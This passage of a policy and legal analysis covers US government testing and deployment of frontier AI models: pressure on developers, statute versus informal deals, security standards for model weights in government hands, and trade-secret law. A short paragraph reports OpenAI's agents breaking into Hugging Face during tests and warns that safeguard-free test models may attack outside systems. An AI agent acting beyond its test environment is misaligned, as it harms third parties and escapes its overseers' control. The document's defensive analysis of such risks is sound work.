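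Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads *Vullo* more broadly, as barring officials from ever trying to suppress protected speech through threats or promises, even if the threat is small or fails. Some lower courts had required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier thinks *Vullo* rejects that test, but the Court did not say so expressly, and she acknowledges that lower courts may miss the change. Her reading would help an AI company that was pressured with the offer of a benefit, such as a place among the government's trusted partners.

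These cases help a company much less if the government wants something other than silence. In the early 1960s President Kennedy was accused of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. Lakier gives this as an example of "jawboning", or informal official pressure, but it had little to do with speech. A demand to test a model is more like the steel case. Congress could probably require such tests by law, so an official who presses for them is not evading the First Amendment.

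The analysis changes if officials punish a company for its public statements, as Lin found they did to Anthropic. Hegseth's order to military contractors is even closer to what the NRA complained about, because he told other companies to cut ties with a critic. A company would also have a plausible speech claim if officials used testing to change the opinions its model expresses.

When a case doesn't involve speech, a company has to find another legal limit, such as the Fifth Amendment right to notice that Anthropic relied on. Property law might offer another. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court limited what an agency can demand from a landowner in exchange for a building permit, even if the owner refuses the demand. An AI developer could try a similar argument if officials held up a license to make it hand over a copy of its model weights. That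 situation would be very different from the land cases, and a judge might well reject the argument.

### Did the terms change under pressure?

If threats drive these agreements, the terms should shift in the government's favor after a threat, companies that sign should find it hard to leave, and companies that refuse should suffer harm beyond losing the contract, since that loss is part of ordinary bargaining.

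| | CAISI testing agreements | 2026 testing framework | Classified contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threat over the terms | None | None | Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic |
| How the terms moved | Renegotiated under Trump; direction unknown | Toward companies: review cut from 90 days to 30 | Mostly toward the Pentagon |
| Harm to a refuser outside the deal | None known | None known | Anthropic lost other federal and private business |
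| Leaving | Probably easy, but agencies keep what they learned | Terms unknown | A developer can withhold new models; the Pentagon could keep using Claude Gov |

The CAISI agreements provide little support for the theory that the threat of compulsion changes what companies agree to. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 without any known threat. Meta and Nvidia have no announced CAISI agreement, but both signed the September accord at the White House, and Nvidia has an agreement for classified networks. So a company can apparently stay in the government's favor without a public CAISI agreement. This comparison is weak, though, because outsiders don't know whether either company refused one, and CAISI can test any model with public weights without permission.

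The renegotiation of the first two memoranda might be better evidence, but without the texts it is impossible to know which side made concessions. NIST announced the new terms in May 2026, two months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. By then the other developers had seen how the administration treated Anthropic's refusal, although that refusal concerned military use.

The threat of compulsion does not always decide the terms. The terms of the 2026 framework moved toward what companies wanted, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the White House reportedly edited the order to address industry concerns. Companies had leverage because officials needed their help and some executives could reach the president directly.

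Ignoring the voluntary framework may be risky for a company. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden find no penalty for staying out, but they warn that a company that does so might have more trouble winning contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming a trusted partner. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, expects that a voluntary framework with many participants could become the standard for judging a company's care. Customers, investors and courts might then punish a company that stayed out, without any official being involved.

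The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June gave developers another reason for caution, because they showed how much a developer could lose if it had poor relations with the government while launching a model. The controls were reportedly meant to improve security, so they are not evidence that officials punished a refusal to test. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also withheld the framework's testing metrics and start date. Without those details, an outside company could not estimate what it would lose by joining or by staying out.

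The classified contracts fit the theory best, but not perfectly. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. By May 2026 eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use", and Google had reportedly accepted weaker control over its safeguards than OpenAI claims to have. Anthropic kept insisting on its limits, and it lost business with civilian agencies and private customers that was unrelated to the contract. Of the three arrangements, this one provides the clearest evidence that refusing can be costly outside the deal.

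The order of events does not prove that fear explains the other companies' terms, because the Pentagon's bargaining position also improved with every model it bought. On February 27 it was about to lose its main supplier and needed OpenAI. When Google negotiated two months later, its competitors had already signed. OpenAI got a stronger clause on domestic surveillance on March 2, after the threat to Anthropic. OpenAI also says it had persuaded the Pentagon to drop a request for a model that rarely refuses. If that is right, a company could reject at least one term without a public penalty.

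Leaving is hardest under the classified contracts. Trump threatened Anthropic with legal consequences if it did not cooperate during the phase-out. The General Services Administration's proposed irrevocable license would make leaving harder for suppliers to civilian agencies too. A company that expects to have trouble leaving should count future demands as part of C, which makes C higher than the first agreement alone suggests.

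### Other reasons to agree

Companies may also sign because the deals benefit them. In the model, these benefits increase B, and if B is large enough, companies sign even without the threat.

Access to government expertise is a strong explanation for why companies agree to testing, as the nuclear agency's list of warning signs shows. Anthropic's nuclear tests and its first test with the British institute both began before it had any agreement with AISI. These tests are the best evidence that at least one company would share models without being threatened, although none of them involved handing over a model for unrestricted use.

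Money explains little about why companies agree to CAISI's tests. It matters much more in deals to supply classified networks, because a supplier that the Pentagon trusts can also sell to the Pentagon's many contractors. Anthropic expected to lose far more from that wider market than from its own contract. Since a company could gain these customers by agreeing to a deal or lose them by refusing, it is hard to tell whether ambition or fear led it to agree.

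Government testing can also improve a company's reputation. A developer that has shown its model to CAISI can tell customers and investors that an independent body has examined it, even if the agency never publishes the results. This helps explain why smaller developers worried about being left out of the framework. In military contracts, however, "any lawful use" language may please officials but anger a company's own staff, as Google found.

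Some companies may share models because they hope federal testing will head off stricter state laws. Sam Altman's praise for national testing in 2024 fits that explanation. But California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment. Companies continued to share models after these laws passed. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because companies could still hope that Congress will override the state laws.

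Finally, some executives may believe that governments should test powerful models. Amodei has proposed making outside testing compulsory, which suggests that fear was not his only reason for taking part. A company can sincerely support a legal requirement and also benefit from it, since it would bind competitors too. But support for testing does not explain why a company would drop limits on military use that it had wanted to keep.

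Expertise, reputation and belief in testing can explain most of what is publicly known about the CAISI agreements. The threat of compulsion is more useful for explaining the concessions in the classified contracts, and perhaps why companies listen when the White House asks to see a model before the British government sees it. The unpublished texts could change this assessment, because a company may have been willing to share a model but reluctant to accept a particular term.

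### Would a statute be better?

Supporters of a statute want companies to know the rules in advance. A law could define which models a company must share, how long a review lasts, and what happens if it refuses. In the model, the company would not have to guess p and L. Brito borrows a similar argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that people can plan only if they can foresee how officials will use their power. A statute could also give small developers the same terms as companies whose chief executives have direct access to the president.

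The risk to security is at least as important, because officials who use pressure in the name of safety can end up with a less secure model. In the invented example, the company accepts a term that costs $120 million only if it feels threatened. That term might be putting a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded government server. Even without a threat, a company considers mainly its own losses from a theft and may give too little thought to the harm a thief could do to everyone else. A law could require the agency to meet security standards before it received anything, and could empower someone outside the agency to check.

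Supporters of a statute dislike the present approach because it relies on promises like the September accord, which a company can keep for years and then abandon when a competitor gets ahead. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans.

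The best case for informal arrangements begins with speed. Officials designed the testing framework in 60 days, while Congress has debated AI for years without passing a testing law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report. A law that named particular tests or measured a model's danger by the computing power used to train it could also become obsolete. Trump still opposes federal legislation, so waiting for a statute might mean having no tests at all.

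Voluntary arrangements can produce better information too. Anthropic gave government testers live access to its filters' scores, which a legislator would probably not have thought to require. Under a law with heavy penalties, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only what the statute listed. A developer in a voluntary arrangement can also protect its model by closing the testers' account if an agency is careless. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials demand the model's weights, which could create more copies for thieves to target than hosted testing does.

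These are good arguments against a rigid or badly drafted law, but weaker arguments against having a law at all. Congress could require hosted access for tests but not a copy of the weights, and let an expert agency update the details. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to deal with uncertainty. The law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives the state powers to check their claims. A similar federal law would partly address Wu's worry about freezing mistakes in place. It would not guarantee candor, but companies could still offer more than the law required.

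A statute is much clearer than an unpublished framework and the threat of unrelated penalties. Its effect on security depends on what it requires companies to hand over and how it requires agencies to protect that material. A law that compelled companies to deliver model weights but left security to the recipient could be worse than the current arrangements.

Even with a testing law, an agency could still use contracts or export controls to press companies for more than the law required, unless Congress limited that as well. A defense bill before Congress in July included one such limit, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). It would prohibit the government from declaring a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still stop buying from that company, but it would need another legal basis to stop its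 contractors from using the company's products.

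## What security rules protect a model in government hands?

Federal agencies' detailed computer security rules apply to any AI model that runs on their computers, but officials wrote nearly all of these rules to protect the government's own information. Work on rules for AI models has begun, but so far the public has seen little beyond the instructions to write them.

### Rules in force and rules still promised

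Four sets of rules were in force before any agency ran a frontier model. FedRAMP covers commercial cloud services, and the Pentagon's Impact Levels add requirements for military data. National security systems, such as intelligence networks, have their own rules. The industrial security program covers companies that handle classified information.

The most important promised rule is the security framework that Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), told the Pentagon to write for the AI systems it acquires. The law expressly covers model weights and the risk of theft. The strictest tier must give a model about the same protection as a national security system gets, and the Pentagon must write the requirements into its contracts with companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI.

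The law covers only the Pentagon's AI, so it would not protect OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos, which belongs to the Energy Department, or a model that CAISI tests. It also sets no deadline for the framework, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. The Pentagon only had to send Congress a status update by June 16. A companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a Pentagon-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within the same 180 days and a report by August 31.

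Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. But on July 13 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have required many more contractors to get an outside assessment. That phase was due to start on November 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which contains the Pentagon's revised contract rules on information security, cites the suspension. The suspension does not directly weaken protections on classified networks, which have separate rules.

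Trump's memorandum of June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promised more:

- a policy for governing AI on national security systems, and a classified annex, by September 3
- a plan for AI computing facilities with high security requirements, also by September 3
- baseline AI security practices for military and intelligence agencies, by October 3
- partnerships to help willing developers protect their technology, for example by vetting staff and securing data centers, by October 3.

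No public version of the baseline practices is known. Officials may have finished them and kept them secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they limit the copying of weights. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovering from data loss or "spillage". None of its public provisions uses the term, but the classified annex might.

### What counts as "appropriate" protection?

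Executive Order 14409 devotes one phrase to how agencies must protect a model they receive before release. According to the text in the Federal Register, the government's access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not define these terms.

A confidentiality rule could limit which officials learn that a model exists and what it can do. A nondisclosure rule would more likely concern people outside the testing agencies, such as contractors or allied governments. The order names no cybersecurity standard, so "appropriate" cybersecurity could mean a well-protected login or a computer with no outside connection.

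Insider-risk rules could require background checks, logs, and a second person's approval for sensitive actions. Agencies with classified networks already run insider threat programs, which President Obama ordered in 2011 after Chelsea Manning gave classified files to WikiLeaks. Agencies use these programs to detect staff who leak government secrets, and could extend them to people who handle model weights.

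Intellectual property rules could stop testers from reconstructing a model's design or distilling it (training another model on its answers). Another rule could limit an agency to testing the model. That would matter most with the NSA, which could use a strong hacking model in its own operations. A top NSA official said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

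It is also unclear whom the requirements bind. They seem to bind the agencies receiving the model, but an insider-risk rule could also require a developer to vet its own staff, and a nondisclosure rule could stop the developer from discussing its model's score on the classified benchmark.

The phrase covers only one step of the process. Before that step, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model, and officials would probably have to test the model to answer. The order sets no protection requirements for that test or for the trusted partners, although a partner such as a small utility would be easier to hack than the NSA. If partners have only hosted access, a thief could misuse their accounts but could not copy the model's weights from their systems.

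The Treasury, the NSA and CISA decide which security rules are appropriate, because they lead the design of the framework with developers. No outside body has to approve their choice. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

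If an agency lost a model, the order alone would give the developer no remedy. It creates no right that a developer can enforce in court, sets no penalty for a careless agency, and does not require anyone to tell the developer about the loss. The developer could stop sharing new models. A separate contract or nondisclosure agreement could give it stronger rights, and other laws might apply.

### The standards that govern the computers

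The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies rely on a shared security assessment of a commercial cloud service instead of each doing its own. Its High level has about 400 controls from a NIST catalog, covering areas such as access, encryption, logging and incident response. This level is meant for unclassified systems, such as those used by police and hospitals, where a breach could have severe or catastrophic effects.

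The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts by law or policy. Level 5 covers more sensitive information of this kind, as well as unclassified national security systems, and requires stronger separation from a provider's other customers. Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret and requires cleared staff, cleared facilities, and a network separate from the public internet.

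Claude received FedRAMP High, Level 4 and Level 5 authorization in June 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. They do not cover classified work, which needs a separately approved cloud or network.

An approved provider may still run its cloud in ways the customer does not expect. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to tell whether their work was safe. Hegseth then banned the practice. An AI developer with weights in such a cloud would have had little chance of discovering the arrangement.

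A committee of federal agencies sets the rules for national security systems, and the NSA's director oversees their security. Under the main instruction, CNSSI 1253, agencies separately rate the harm from a leak, tampering and loss of service, then choose controls to match. They can add an "overlay", a set of extra controls for a particular kind of system or information. Officials could write one for model weights without replacing the existing rules.

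A facility clearance makes a company eligible to handle classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the company. Government investigators then examine its ownership for foreign influence and vet its senior managers. The company must also run an insider threat program and report suspected leaks. No equivalent process lets a developer check whether an agency can protect the developer's secrets.

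### Do these rules protect the weights?

Critics usually say that these rules protect government data well but do not treat model weights as the asset most worth stealing, and they are mostly right about how the rules work. An agency chooses a system's controls based on how much losing the information on it would harm the government. Commercial weights are not government secrets, so a frontier model could end up under the same controls as harmless office documents. Section 1513 suggests that Congress saw a gap, because it calls for security in proportion to the risk of someone stealing or tampering with the AI itself.

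But a good security control works regardless of what a thief wants to steal. A hacker who cannot reach a classified network cannot steal war plans or model weights from it. If an agency trains a model further on classified data, the new weights may reveal some of that data, so the agency would have to treat them as classified too. The criticism therefore applies less to such a model than to an unmodified commercial one.

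The criticism is also stronger when applied to insider threats. In 2016, a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole the agency's hacking tools from a closed network. An internal review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA did not properly monitor the network's users or effectively control removable drives, and staff shared administrator passwords. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. Frontier weights also take up terabytes, so a similar lapse could expose a whole model. Agencies may have improved their security in the ten years since the theft, but outsiders can't check how much.

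A government copy adds to the risk of theft even if the agency guards it better than the developer guards the original. RAND warns that thieves can still steal well-protected weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. To use invented figures, if thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and an independent 2 percent chance of stealing the agency's, the chance of at least one theft rises from 5 percent to 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 6.9 percent.

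### Comparison with RAND's security levels

RAND's study of model weights, last revised in June 2024, describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with more than 30 experts. It included several government standards, but only as parts of much longer lists.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Government standards or guidance on RAND's list |
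|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic CISA guidance |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | CISA guidance and NIST's secure software framework |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | NIST's rules for controlled unclassified information; CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

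A cloud with FedRAMP High approval therefore meets one of the SL4 requirements. It would also need four independent layers of security, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and regular tests in which its own staff try to steal the weights. For SL5, RAND recommended eight layers and a completely isolated network for stored weights. It considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

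RAND designed its levels for AI companies, whose customers need to reach the models online. It did not assume the advantage a laboratory gets from running a model on a closed network. An Impact Level 6 network might therefore resist remote attackers better than its certificates suggest, but too little is public to assign a RAND level to any real deployment.

The levels may also be getting out of date. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the RAND study's lead author for a national program, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Measures that RAND expected to stop a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group if it uses an AI model that is good at hacking.

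*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt government rules to model weights. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former NSA cybersecurity director. The full standard will start from Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, but it shows what these specialists would add to the government's rules.

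Under the draft, weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas within a network with no outside connection. Only approved and digitally signed code could run there. Each enclave would have to be in one building, with two authorized people present in the secure area. The draft borrows many government methods to protect the weights, including the construction rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets.

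### Controls that match

Classified networks are separated from the internet, which keeps outsiders away from everything on them. But such a network may connect many offices and thousands of users, and an attacker who gets onto it may be able to reach the weights. RAND's higher security levels and the SL5 draft would add another barrier around the weights.

The government is probably better than developers at vetting staff, since it has investigators and legal powers that private employers lack. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. But a clearance mainly shows that someone is eligible to see classified information, and an agency still has to decide whether that person needs access to the weights.

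Federal standards also require extensive logging. Logs help only if they record attempts to copy the weights and someone reads them in time. The developer may not be able to help with this monitoring. Anthropic, for example, could not even see the risk scores that Claude Gov gave to military users' prompts.

### Controls that may be missing

The clearest omission from the rules is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware let out only 10 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take more than six years. The slower rate would still allow roughly 2,500 tokens of text per second, enough for about 500 people reading answers at once.

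The thief could still walk out with a drive, so this control also needs guards and searches. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits work and how much they would interfere with normal use. The limits seem most practical for a small group of testers or nuclear scientists. A platform with a million military users would need a much higher limit, which would weaken the control.

None of the existing standards described here sets such a limit specifically for weights. An agency may have added its own and would have good reason not to publish the details.

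RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. Thousands of people can use a model without having access to its weights. But Trump's June memorandum ordered exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves". If agencies exchange weights and not only hosted access, they will create more copies and need more administrators. RAND instead recommends keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems.

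No public term in any of the arrangements lets a developer audit the security of a copy in government hands. Agencies might object that an inspection would expose their secret work. But a cleared employee of the developer, or an outside inspector acceptable to both sides, could examine storage, access lists and logs without reading users' prompts. OpenAI's cleared engineers might be able to do some of this on Pentagon networks, but the government blacked out the part of the contract that covers their oversight powers.

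The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but it also means that a developer who discovers a serious flaw in the model cannot act alone. Remote shutdown would be little use after a theft, because the thief could run the stolen copy elsewhere. The developer therefore needs early warning more than remote control.

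Under existing rules, that warning goes to the government. Pentagon contractors, for example, must report many cyber incidents within 72 hours. But the rules do not generally require an agency to tell the developer of software on the affected system. The House Armed Services Committee's text for next year's defense bill includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program is still only a proposal, and it would help a developer only if the developer received the reports.

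Deletion is a smaller problem technically, because agencies already have procedures for wiping storage. But a developer needs proof that the agency wiped every copy, including backups. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products in March, it did not make clear whether that meant destroying the weights, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have received any confirmation of deletion.

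Stricter security could also slow AI development, and Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh that against the benefits. In a study of American security compliance programs, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small companies out. These risks are a reason to concentrate the most expensive controls on the few models whose theft would do the most harm.

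### Test versions with safeguards removed

When NIST announced that developers give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, it mentioned no extra security conditions for those models. Someone who stole the weights of one could immediately use it to plan a cyberattack. Stealing the ordinary version might only delay this, because people with the weights can often train away a model's refusals at modest cost. Removing safeguards therefore increases the danger of theft less than it seems to.

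A stolen tester's account is a bigger risk than a stolen ordinary account because it may have neither the model's refusals nor the developer's filters. The best protections are simple ones, such as accounts that expire when testing ends and work only from approved computers. RAND also recommends limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make.

The model itself can cause harm during a test. Testers often let it run commands on a virtual computer, and a version trained not to refuse may be more likely to attack systems outside it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that summer. An agency that tests hacking ability therefore needs to contain the model as well as keep intruders out, even when the weights are on the developer's servers.

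Agencies also have to protect their notes, which remain valuable after the test account closes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to this kind of knowledge, listing 44 ways to steal it and defining another five security levels. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could create a target for attackers. That could happen even if no agency held a copy of the weights.

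### When the weights stay with the developer

Hosted access removes the largest risk that sharing adds, because there is no government copy to steal. An attacker might still use the model's answers to train an imitation, but this takes many requests and usually produces a less capable model.

The weights are then only as safe as the developer keeps them. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the SL5 draft, said in a talk, *Security*, that AI companies sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A copy on an agency's systems would be another target, though the agency might guard it better than that. Securing that copy also wouldn't protect the original, whereas improving the developer's security would.

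Hosted access does not suit classified questions, because the agency would have to send them to the developer's servers. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area. This could let the agency run the model on its own computers without being able to read the weights, and the developer would not see the questions. RAND's experts agreed that this could greatly improve security, but the technology was not ready for routine use in 2024.

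Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and commercial products generally do not aim to stop physical attacks. Anyone who works where the computers are could attempt one, so the technology is weakest against the people a developer has most reason to worry about when it hands over a copy of its model.

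### Security conditions in each arrangement

In the table, "documented" means that an official, a court or a company has publicly described the condition. "Promised" means that officials have announced or reportedly planned it, without public evidence that it is in place. Some documented conditions apply to only one deployment.

| Condition | CAISI testing | 2026 testing framework | Classified deployment |
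|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | Undisclosed; testers in the best-documented test did not need a copy | Promised: "high-security environments", on unknown computers | Documented for Los Alamos and partly for Claude Gov; undisclosed for most others |
| Access list | Undisclosed; people from several agencies may take part | Promised: limits on employees' access, according to press reports | Undisclosed; staff need clearances, but who can copy the weights is unknown |
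| Logging | Undisclosed; a developer that hosts the model can keep its own logs | Promised: detailed logs of users, according to press reports | Documented: federal standards require system logs, but developers may not see them |
| Deletion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, including for the Claude models the Pentagon is removing |
| Breach notice to the developer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; contractors must report many incidents to the government |
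| Audit by or for the developer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the government assesses its cloud providers |

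## What legal limits bind an agency that has been given a model?

Federal law protects business secrets in government files mainly against disclosure. An agency that keeps a model secret may break no law by using it in ways the developer dislikes, unless it has promised not to use it in those ways. A developer's legal position therefore depends largely on what the agency agreed to before it received the model.

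The weights of a closed model should easily qualify as a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court used a definition that covers any "compilation of information" that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. Unpublished filter designs and test results could qualify too. But the Court noted that owners lose their property right if they disclose a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. If a developer hands over a model without a written promise of confidentiality, a competitor that later obtains the model could argue that it was no longer secret.

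### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to reveal business secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

The Act restricts agencies as well as individual leakers. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a Pentagon agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act applies to official decisions to disclose information, and that an agency's regulation cannot authorize a disclosure unless Congress granted the power to make it and the agency followed the required procedures, such as asking for public comment. The Labor Department's disclosure rules, which relied on an executive order, did not meet these requirements. By the same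 reasoning, Executive Order 14409 probably could not authorize officials to give a developer's secrets to trusted partners without the developer's consent.

The Act places far fewer limits on how an agency uses a secret internally. In *Monsanto*, the Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not violate the Act by using one company's data to judge another company's application, because that did not make the data known outside the agency. So the NSA could probably take a model it received for testing and use it in its own operations without violating the Act. It is less clear whether one agency may pass a secret to another. The Act bans making a secret known "in any manner", but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a partial dissent, thought it most likely did not cover use between agencies.

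The Act also may not cover many people who handle models. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to the Justice Department's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act's text adds a few other groups, such as private-sector staff on certain exchanges with agencies. But a contractor employs the staff at Los Alamos, so the Act may not cover the people guarding OpenAI's weights there. A separate law against stealing trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) applies to anyone, but it targets people who steal for someone's economic benefit. Neither law punishes an agency for security so poor that a spy can copy the weights.

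Prosecutions under the Act are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two in fiscal year 2026. This may be because most officials obey the law, but a developer should not expect prosecutors to prosecute every leak.

### Freedom of information requests

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. Several federal appeals courts used to treat information as confidential only if its release would make it harder for the government to collect such information or cause the company "substantial" competitive harm. From 1992, the appeals court in Washington applied a test that was easier to meet for information that companies had provided voluntarily.

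In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The stores kept these figures private, and the department had long promised to do the same. The Court held that these two facts were enough to make the figures confidential. It did not decide whether information remains confidential if the agency never promised to protect it.

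Weights that an agency had promised in writing to keep secret would clearly pass this test. Without a promise, the outcome would depend on how the question the Court left open is answered. If the developer hosts the model, the agency has no copy of the weights to release, so a dispute would more likely concern documents about the model. Exemption 4 fits a company's own documents better than the conclusions of government testers, because the agency did not obtain those conclusions from someone else. Officials might still withhold them on other grounds, such as classification.

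The exemption allows agencies to withhold information but does not require them to, as the Court had held in *Chrysler*. A developer also cannot count on an agency to defend its secrets in court. After losing to the newspaper at trial, the Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal. It alerted the stores, and their trade association took over the case.

Companies can also invoke the Trade Secrets Act to prevent a release. Those that sue to stop an agency from releasing their information usually argue that doing so would violate the Act, according to the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide* (2004). But the protection is uncertain for some information that Executive Order 14409 encourages companies to share. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order does not address whether companies' submissions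 to its new clearinghouse for software flaws could be released under FOIA. The order also does not bar officials from using those submissions against the companies in enforcement cases.

### What a software license allows

A commercial software license can limit how the agency that buys the software uses it, which the Trade Secrets Act largely does not do. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, officials must accept the licenses that companies normally offer the public, unless those licenses conflict with procurement law or do not meet users' needs. The *Policy* section also bars officials from requiring a company to give up rights to its software, including rights to modify, copy or disclose it, unless both sides agree.

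The government then gets "only the rights specified in the license", under DFARS's *Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*. If it needs more rights, it must negotiate for them and list them in the contract. DFARS's *Contract clause* section prescribes no standard clause for these rights. SamSearch's *Computer software*, a guide to the rules for civilian agencies, describes a similar approach.

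A developer could therefore license a model for testing on one network, and the agency would have no right to copy it to another. But the Pentagon can still make broad rights a condition of the contract, and a company that signs an "any lawful use" clause has agreed to transfer those rights. The rules do not govern a CAISI test under a memorandum, because CAISI is not buying software. "Other transaction" agreements for prototypes are exempt from most purchasing rules, so a developer that signs one has to negotiate all of its protections.

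The General Services Administration has tried to change the default with a proposed AI clause. The March draft included an irrevocable license that would have lasted only as long as the contract (Venable, 2026), but the draft would also have overridden a seller's commercial terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). In June the agency proposed a milder version that dropped the sweeping license and exempted trade secrets from the documents contractors must provide (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

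### Monsanto and the value of a promise

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Monsanto* is the leading case on how this applies to secrets a company has given the government. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and had to submit the data to register the pesticides for sale in the United States. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of the data and consider it when competitors applied to register similar products.

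The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and Congress had changed the rules twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Result | Similar AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use or disclose the data | No taking | A memorandum that mentions neither secrecy nor limits on use |
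| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | No disclosure of designated trade secrets, and no use of them for competitors' applications | A taking if the agency broke this promise and Monsanto did not receive full compensation | A license that promises secrecy and restricts use |
| After September 30, 1978 | Notice of how the agency could later use and disclose the data | No taking | A license that permits the disputed use |

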